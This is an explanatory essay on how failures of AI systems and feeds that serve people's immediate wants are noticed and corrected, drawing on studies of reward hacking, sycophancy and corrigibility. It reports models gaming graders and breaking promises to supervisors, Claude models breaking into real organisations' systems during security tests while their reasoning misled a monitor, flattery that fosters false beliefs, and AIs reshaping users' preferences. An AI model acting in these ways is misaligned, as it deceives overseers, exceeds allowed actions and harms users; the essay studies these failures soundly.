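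Researchers tested snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late snapshot broke it 87% and 9% of the time in the same two conditions, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

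They also averaged results from 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The models' tendency to side with the grader trended upward during training, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed little. The coding results look more like a gradual rise than a threshold, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The promise test compared only two snapshots, so it can't show whether the change between them was smooth.

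Someone who counted how often the models mentioned graders could easily have missed how much more their thoughts about graders had come to affect their choices. In a separate set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two snapshots from the o3 line openly reasoned about graders in 30% and 32% of transcripts. Some models also recognized the conflict as a test, and one sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

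Researchers have begun to describe this sort of growth mathematically. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

The covariance is positive when attempts with the trait tend to receive more reward. A trait can therefore spread without anyone intending to reward it, as long as it tends to occur alongside something that is rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

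A simplified example shows why such growth can look sudden. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts, and cheating earns an average reward of 0.9 while honest work earns 0.6. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward, the odds of cheating rise by half every round.

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
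| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The pressure was the same throughout, but a developer who tested the model only after rounds 5 and 15 would probably think something dramatic had happened in between. A developer who had looked for this kind of cheating while it was still rare, and plotted its odds on a logarithmic scale, would have seen a straight line and could have predicted the result. If the model had cheated in only one attempt in 10,000 at the start, reaching the same levels would have taken about eleven more rounds, and the first few tests would probably have found nothing.

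Changing the training tasks might produce a real threshold beyond which reward-seeking dominates. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that is initially very rare can still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. When the initial frequency of reward-seeking is plotted against task variety on logarithmic scales, the threshold is roughly a straight line. If real training worked this way, a developer could cross the threshold abruptly even though they could have predicted where it was.

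### Do more capable models cheat more?

Reward-seeking can spread abruptly beyond coding exercises, according to Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage*, which the blogger arngrimr quotes at some length in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*. When a model learned to cheat on its training tasks, its scores on all of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour worsened sharply at the same point, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those other ways. The scores showed the change clearly once it had occurred, but the result surprised Anthropic.

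Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a later experiment that produced a narrower failure. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst faulty tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on ungraded alignment tests. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but could be led into such behaviour when the researchers told it that they would grade it and made the grader obvious. A safety test without the grader would not have revealed the problem. This resembles a context disaster, except that the change came from the model's surroundings and required no increase in its capability.

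Comparisons between released models don't show cheating rising steadily with capability. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in that set-up. By December 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on a different benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other companies cheated at least 10% of the time.

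The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly. But they suggest that developers can reduce this kind of failure after noticing it, and that what they do about it can matter more than a model's general capability. Gray Swan still thinks the cheating rate has to be very close to zero, because an agent may have many chances to cheat in a day.

Larger models also seem to be less misaligned. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, for four current models. On an automated misalignment scale where lower is better, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of when someone is testing them, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

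His post also shows how much the shape of a curve depends on the measure of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. Any difference in cheating between them would look like a vertical jump when plotted against pretraining loss, but could be part of a gentle slope when plotted against the index.

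Low cheating rates could also mean that models are hiding their cheating better. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He is known for the gradual scenario, but he now also warns that a large group of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

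In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that cheating escalates as optimization increases. In their sequence, models first exaggerate features that graders like, such as length or flattery, then invent plausible reasoning, then exploit the grader's weaknesses, and finally tamper with the tests or tools around them. If models usually follow this order, developers should see milder forms as a warning before cheating becomes serious. However, Wang and colleagues assembled the sequence from many separate studies, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that followed one model through every stage.

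### Harm during safety tests

In 2026, some Claude models did real harm while trying to complete security challenges that Anthropic had given them. Their instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but it had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into the systems of real organizations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The company found all three on 24 July, the day after it began looking. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but the harm went unnoticed for roughly three months in one case and seven in another.

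Deciding what had gone wrong also took time. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a closer analysis, it concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before, but its pre-release audits had not shown that they could become this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the most worrying incident even when applied afterwards, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

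### What the experimenters counted as true value

Most of these failures are misfires, so they are weak evidence about wishes that people would come to regret.

In Pan and colleagues' COVID-19 case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both average intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward still fell, because early restrictions with few visible infections might anger the public. But people angry at the time might later be grateful, so the sudden failure could have been an improvement by the standard of what they would want on reflection.

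The diabetes case raises a similar problem. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a loss for a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. After a severe episode, that patient might well wish they had paid more.

Gao and colleagues' gold model has the opposite weakness. It learned from people's comparisons of answers, so it could give a high score to a confident answer that people preferred but would have rejected after checking it. The scores it gave might keep rising while the answers got worse by the standard people would use on reflection. To detect that, an experimenter would have to ask people for their judgement, give them more information or time, and ask again. None of these experiments did so.

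## What happened when deployed products served people's immediate wants?

Companies already run products that act on people's immediate wants, and researchers have asked some users what they think of the results. Social media feeds are the oldest large-scale example. A platform such as Twitter (now X) predicts which posts a user will share, reply to or linger over, and shows those first. This method, called engagement ranking, uses behaviour in the moment as a proxy for what people want, so it takes little account of what they would want on reflection.

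### Why longer visits can be worth less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what would happen if a platform sincerely wanted to make its users happy but could observe only their behaviour. This sets aside the need to make money, which critics of social media companies often blame. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

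The model treats each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, while system 2 thinks ahead, and only system 2's preferences count as what the user really wants. Each post has a probability p of catching system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next post without deciding anything. Otherwise system 2 chooses whether to stay. A post is worth v to system 2 on average until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The average number of posts in a visit, T, and the user's average net gain, S, are then

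T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the posts that system 2 wants. The second covers the posts that system 1 keeps scrolling through after system 2 wants to stop. If S would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user then wants an average of ten posts per visit and gains 5 from them. The platform now makes its posts catchier, which raises p and changes nothing else.

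| Chance that a post catches system 1 (p) | Average posts per visit | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83% | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

The platform can measure how long people stay but not what they gain. Its measure keeps improving until the user suddenly quits, or goes "cold turkey" in Kleinberg and colleagues' term, even though the user's gain has been falling from the start. A gradual harm can therefore produce an abrupt signal, and the platform can't tell from the date the user quits when the harm began.

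Better posts would have produced the same early data. If p stayed at zero and q rose to about 0.93, visits would also grow to 15 posts, but the user's gain would rise to 7.5. A platform that knew only the length of visits could not tell whether its posts had become better or just catchier. They could also have become both. If catchier posts are also more enjoyable, the user's gain can rise for a while before it falls, much as the gold scores did in the language model experiments.

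In this model the user is never worse off than with no platform, because system 2 knows roughly what a visit is worth and can stay away. That seems too optimistic. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. If people left as soon as their visits stopped being worthwhile, those who became happier would already have quit before the experiments.

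### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether users' behaviour differs from their stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in random order, without first seeing them in their feed, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

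The tweets that engagement ranking selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Overall, readers still wanted tweets like these slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06, but they wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18.

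Twitter's internal experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. In a survey, users' answers mildly supported the ranking on most subjects but contradicted it on politics. Showing them the political tweets was therefore mostly a mistake, because they disliked those tweets at the time, and a survey question was enough to reveal it.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that followed people's answers. They ranked each participant's twenty or so tweets by whether the participant wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. The new feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. This looks more like a case of people getting what they asked for and regretting it, since some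 of them might later wish they had heard more from people they disagreed with. With millions of posts to draw on instead of about twenty, a platform might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome. A version of the simulated feed that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets already did better.

The audit covered a single point in time, so it can't show when the harm began or whether the feelings lasted. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram restored chronological feeds or removed reshared posts, among other changes, and found no effect on polarization.

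*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test with 9,386 people around the 2024 American election. For up to six months, a browser extension either left participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds unchanged or replaced them with one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

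On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so this would offset roughly two and a half years of growth. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A platform might therefore be able to reduce polarization a little without losing its audience.

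The participants, however, reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't change. The researchers decided which content was good for society, and their decision may not match what users would want after thinking about it. The small effects also don't prove that engagement ranking does little harm, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people had an incentive to post.

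### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users can give more explicit feedback than social media users, because they can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that it had trained partly on these ratings. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

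OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake in unusual detail. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. This update added the thumbs ratings as another signal and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

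The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release evaluations didn't measure sycophancy either, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

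The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Staff therefore detected the problem about three days after the release began and finished reversing it less than two days later.

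This is the clearest example of a sudden failure in a deployed product. It was sudden because OpenAI changed what training rewarded and then released the resulting model to all its users within two days, so it doesn't show that a system became dangerous by becoming more capable.

OpenAI still had the old model, so it could easily undo the update, but it could not reverse whatever people had done on the new model's advice over the weekend. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even if the user trials went well.

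Developers still have good reasons to use ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another system that learns from users' "Love" reactions to answers. A scoring model predicted how often users would react this way, and its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate across ten past updates. More frequent Love reactions also correlated with users returning over the long term. But the developers combine the signal with separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

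Some people notice flattery because it annoys them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users discussing ChatGPT considered its flattery irritating rather than harmful. Compliments at the start of an answer, for instance, slowed them down. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned something like addiction, and about 0.26% of users worried that the praise would inflate people's opinion of themselves. These figures measure complaints, so they can't show how common the harms were.

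Correcting flattery also brings complaints. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that users objected when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. They suggest letting people choose between an assistant that follows instructions, one that works through problems with them and one that challenges them. This would at least let people ask for criticism in advance, although those who most need it may not choose it.

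### Flattery that people like

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew flattered people so heavily that it became a news story. Ordinary flattery attracts less attention. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the withdrawn one. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The tests date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these models.

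The paper also reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had blamed the writer, then read an answer that either defended or criticized their behaviour. Those who read the flattering answer considered themselves more in the right, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

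In the third experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who talked to the flattering chatbot considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Participants in the experiments also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 50% of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

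People rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering chatbot again for similar questions. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. People trusted an answer less when told it came from an AI, but the answer influenced their judgement just as much.

These experiments have two weaknesses. First, the live chats had no neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the instructions, which told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference may therefore come from people who lost confidence after harsh criticism. Second, the researchers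 deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, and nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologize may have done nothing wrong.

The participants also gave their ratings before the researchers told them that the chatbot's attitude was part of the experiment, so the ratings reflect how people felt about flattery while they still took it for honest advice.

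*RLHS* (2025) had participants use a chatbot to help them decide whether to buy something, rate its help immediately, and rate it again after learning how things would have turned out. For a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, average satisfaction was 3.74 at first and fell significantly in hindsight. Another chatbot, trained on feedback that took simulated later outcomes into account, scored marginally lower at first, but its hindsight rating of 3.71 was significantly higher than the first chatbot's. The study measured regret directly and showed that developers can train chatbots to reduce it. But a shopper soon learns whether a product has the feature they wanted, while someone who never apologized to a friend may not find out what an apology would have achieved.

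Other effects take longer to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that the change its title describes developed gradually over 12 sessions in three weeks, so a test of a single conversation could not have detected it. Anderson and colleagues argue that most evaluations have the same limitation, and cite evidence that people readily take an assistant's personal advice without becoming any better off. They also discuss reports from families of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. In these reports, the trouble usually built up over weeks, with growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, and rarely came from one terrible answer.

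### Regret and continued belief among Claude users

*Who's in Charge?* looked for such harms in ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Its researchers, some of them at Anthropic, had Claude models grade and summarize the conversations to protect users' privacy. They looked for exchanges that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. They called this potential for disempowerment, and separately counted conversations that contained signs that harm had occurred.

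Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In the paper's example of 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. A moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

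Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. People in the first group had come to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most expressed no regret, because they still held their beliefs. People in the second group had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. Many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

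The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which someone had adopted a false belief. They gave one far less often when someone had acted against their own values. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore learn about many of the messages people regretted, but would see high ratings for conversations in which people adopted false beliefs.

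This doesn't mean training on preferences always makes matters worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and applied best-of-n sampling, with up to 32 answers to each prompt. Choosing from more answers barely raised or lowered the share of disempowering ones. The scoring model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' taste for validation.

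The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed, and nobody knows how much of the rise came from the models. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer and then declined towards the end of the year.

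All of these rates come from one company's product. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and would have missed anyone who regretted Claude's advice a week later and never mentioned it. The graders were also imperfect, although more than 95% of their ratings fell within one severity level of a human's.

### The cases side by side

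A short detection lag helped OpenAI but did little for people who had already sent a message they regretted.

| Case | How fast the harm came | Who noticed, and how | What people corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking on Twitter | No known starting date | Researchers, by asking users about individual tweets | Users could switch to a chronological feed, and researchers tested other rankings |
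| GPT-4o update | Within days, after a two-day release | OpenAI, from usage, user feedback and internal signals, after about three days | OpenAI restored the old model in less than two more days |
| Everyday flattery by chatbots | Within one conversation for people's judgement, over weeks for their relationships | Researchers, by comparing groups of users | OpenAI added tests before release, but users still liked flattery |
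| False beliefs among Claude users | Often grew during a conversation | Researchers, from the conversations | Most of the users went on believing |
| Messages that Claude wrote and users regretted | As soon as the user sent the message | The users themselves, often at once | Often nothing, because the message had already done damage |

The table can't include failures nobody noticed, so it probably makes detection look faster and more reliable than it is. The GPT-4o update may be in the table only because its flattery was so crude. A model half as flattering might have passed the same tests and stayed in use for months.

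These systems also remained under human control. Twitter could change its ranking at any time, and OpenAI could withdraw a model without the model resisting. The quick rollback of GPT-4o is good evidence that a company can correct a sudden failure in an ordinary product, but we can infer very little from it about a system that could prevent its own replacement.

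## Would people notice the failure, and could they still stop it?

Complaints and bad ratings give little warning about an AI that serves people's present wants, because such an AI is good at producing present satisfaction. As it becomes more capable, its users will be more satisfied whether or not it does them any good. It may also change what they want, and then even users who answer a survey honestly will report nothing wrong.

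### Satisfaction that the system produces itself

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she eats badly without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

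Most methods of training AI on people's preferences assume those preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead model a person whose ratings of the AI's actions depend on their state of mind, which those actions can change. In their simplest case, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates the conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates them at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories score as follows.

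| Whose ratings count | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's in each round | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The same things happen to Bob in every row. An AI that maximizes his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead. An AI that maximizes his final ratings will convert him even if it plans only one round ahead, because the converted Bob approves of the conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to this second AI, because people judge an answer after reading it. Unless developers take precautions, training may therefore reward a model for winning people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

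Using Bob's original ratings protects him here, but it would not if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences. The AI would then keep him believing the theories, and would draw him back in if he recovered. Asking him again every year might not help, because he would give the same answer.

Developers could also make the AI more short-sighted. If it planned only one round ahead and used Bob's current ratings, it would gain nothing by converting him. But a short-sighted system will also choose clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

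Influence can also be good for people. The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and later loves to play, and most parents would be grateful to the teacher. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone may not settle which version of a person to trust. They compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious accepts a plan only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing, and for Bob, only doing nothing passes. Another of the eight, extrapolated volition, gives one set of preferences authority over the rest, which works if someone has picked the right set.

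Bob may never notice the harm himself. His sister may still remember what he used to be like, and researchers can compare him with people who never used the system. But both kinds of evidence become scarcer as more people use it, and if nearly everyone changes in the same direction, there may be nobody left who finds the change strange.

### What judging by later preferences would require

*Constructive Alignment* proposes judging the whole course of a person's interactions with an AI by how that person sees it later. At a chosen time, the person looks back and considers whether they would have preferred some readily available alternative. Their dissatisfaction must stay below a set limit.

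Alice's assistant would pass this test easily, so the proposal also limits how much the AI may influence a person's preferences. The limit is measured against how those preferences would have developed under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a tutoring program, lessons with a human tutor. The AI must also avoid increasing the person's factual errors or causing too much conflict between their short-term wants and their deeper values. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

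A developer who took this seriously would probably have to follow the same users for months or years, with a comparison group on the baseline. Researchers would ask both groups what they believed and wanted, and later whether they endorsed what had happened. Before releasing a new design, the developer would also need to forecast how it would change people. The questions themselves could also affect the answers. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its survival rate rather than its death rate.

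The proposal leaves open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits, which baseline to use and when to ask people to look back. These choices could easily decide the result. For example, Alice might be content after one year but full of regret after ten. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is also a poor fit for someone with a gambling addiction, who may need a lot of influence.

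Its formulas also have some gaps. The limit meant to control the speed of change caps how far someone may be from the baseline at any moment, so a system could move them to the cap overnight. The distance is also measured between averages. If a developer estimated it by comparing two groups of users, and a feed had moved half of one group ten points left and the other half ten points right, the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the spread of views in the two groups would reveal this, and a separate limit on weekly change would control the speed.

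### The argument from "stop"

People may not need to measure all this if the AI reliably stops when they tell it to. Christiano made the best case for this view before he wrote his gradual failure scenario. His Arbital post *Act based agents* describes agents that follow their user's short-term preferences about each action instead of pursuing a distant goal on the user's behalf. One type, the approval-directed agent, takes whichever action the user would most approve of. Christiano uses "short-term preferences" to mean what someone would want the agent to do next if they had a long time to think about it, which can differ from their first impulse.

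In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argues that such an agent would accept correction without a mechanism built for that purpose. Its user wants it to turn off when they press the off button, so it turns off. They also want it to keep them informed and not lie to them. An agent needs only a rough understanding of people to predict these wishes. An agent with long-term goals of its own is more dangerous, because it may accept correction only as a means to those goals. If its goals differ even slightly from the user's, it could achieve them better by resisting.

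Christiano also expects such agents to improve. An agent with an imperfect picture of what its user wants can still predict that the user would want that picture corrected, so it helps correct it. It also prefers to build successors that share the user's preferences rather than its mistaken version of them. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam, since a small misstep in a ravine doesn't end in a fall. If he is right, each harm from acting on unreflective wants should usually be small, and people could correct one mistake before the next.

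The agent has only as much foresight as its user, so it acts wisely only if the user is wise. Christiano thinks this is less demanding than it sounds. Users can get help from other AIs or from experts they trust, and he is fine with a person taking a few days to evaluate a decision that the agent makes in seconds. If people can't understand how an action helps them, the agent doesn't take it. Competition would put pressure on such a slow arrangement. Christiano also concedes that an agent that learned to accept correction in training might fail to do so in unfamiliar situations.

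### When "stop" comes too late, or never

Being able to turn a system off helps only if someone wants to do it, and people often don't want to until the damage is done. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research suggesting that people can become less willing to stop as time passes. They tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak, and they persist with failing projects because of what they have already invested. They also plan to give something up next month, then change their minds when the time comes.

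An agent of the kind Christiano describes should help here, because it is supposed to keep its users informed and help them clarify what they want. But Alice may not want to hear about her health any more. If the agent follows only what she wants now, it will stay silent. It may tell her anyway if it follows what she would want after long thought, but that requires extrapolating her wishes a little. The argument that users can say "stop" is therefore stronger for an agent that already does some extrapolation than for one that acts only on unreflective preferences.

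Some acts also cannot be undone. Yudkowsky objected that an agent might predict people's approval with a faulty general rule, for example that they approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, and then kill them by following that rule. Christiano replied on Arbital that this would be a comically bad prediction, since it is easy to guess that people won't endorse actions that leave them dead. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, agreed as long as the agent chooses among the sorts of things people ordinarily do. He expected edge instantiation to return if the agent searches more widely for whatever would get the most approval.

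Christiano's reply is convincing about death, which almost everyone rejects in advance. It is less convincing about irreversible acts that people approve of at the time but regret later, such as selling the family home in a hurry or cutting off a brother after a quarrel. In these cases, the agent correctly predicts that they will approve.

Approval also has to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer would rate the best action 1 and every other action 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying off, so the agent crosses. If the overseer would instead rate a fatal crossing at −1,000, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9, and the agent stays off.

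The argument is hardest to defend when the AI has influenced whether people want to stop it. Christiano partly answers this worry. He thinks an agent that considers an action because it is manipulative could easily predict that its overseer would object, and that it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to devise one that does. These points address deliberate manipulation better than drift in what people want.

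Suppose an agent chooses political posts for a man whose views are at 10 on a scale from 0 (mild) to 100 (extreme). He welcomes posts up to 2 points more extreme than his own views, so at the start he would refuse anything above 12. Each week the agent shows him posts at that limit, and he adopts their position. After 30 weeks his views are at 70, and he has approved of every post. The agent would have stopped at any point if he had asked. To notice the problem, it would have to compare his views with those he held 30 weeks earlier, which is roughly what *Constructive Alignment* recommends that developers do.

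### How much time people have

A failure is correctable if D + R < P, where D is the time people take to detect it, R is the time they take to reverse it, and P is the time until the harm becomes permanent. Three invented cases illustrate this.

A school introduces an AI tutor that gives quick answers because pupils like them. Exams after 10 months show that the pupils can no longer write well on their own. It takes 8 months to change the tutor and teach them what they missed. The pupils leave school after 36 months, and few would catch up after that.

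Doctors in a hospital network come to rely on an AI to read scans, and they lose the skill themselves. Everyone is happy with this for 12 years, until new scanners make the AI unreliable and hardly anyone can check its work. Training enough doctors to read scans again would take 8 years, but the last ones able to teach them retire in year 15.

Suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to undercut a rival whatever it takes, and the agent cuts every price to a penny. He sees this on his screen within 5 seconds but needs another 60 to halt sales. After 20 seconds, customers have placed enough binding orders to ruin him.

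| Case | D | R | D + R | P | Correctable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 10 months | 8 months | 18 months | 36 months | Yes, with 18 months to spare |
| Scan reader | 12 years | 8 years | 20 years | 15 years | No, 5 years too late |
| Price cutter | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 65 seconds | 20 seconds | No, 45 seconds too late |

The hospitals fail despite having fifteen years, because nobody looks for the harm while everyone likes the AI. If they had tested their doctors without the AI every year and caught the decline after two years, they would have finished the repair in year 10.

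Better monitoring would barely help the shopkeeper, because it could save him at most 5 seconds. He needs more time before the damage becomes permanent. If orders became binding only after a minute, P would rise to 80 seconds and he would have 15 seconds to spare. Such delays protect well against misfires, which people recognize at once, but much less against a wish that someone will take ten years to regret.

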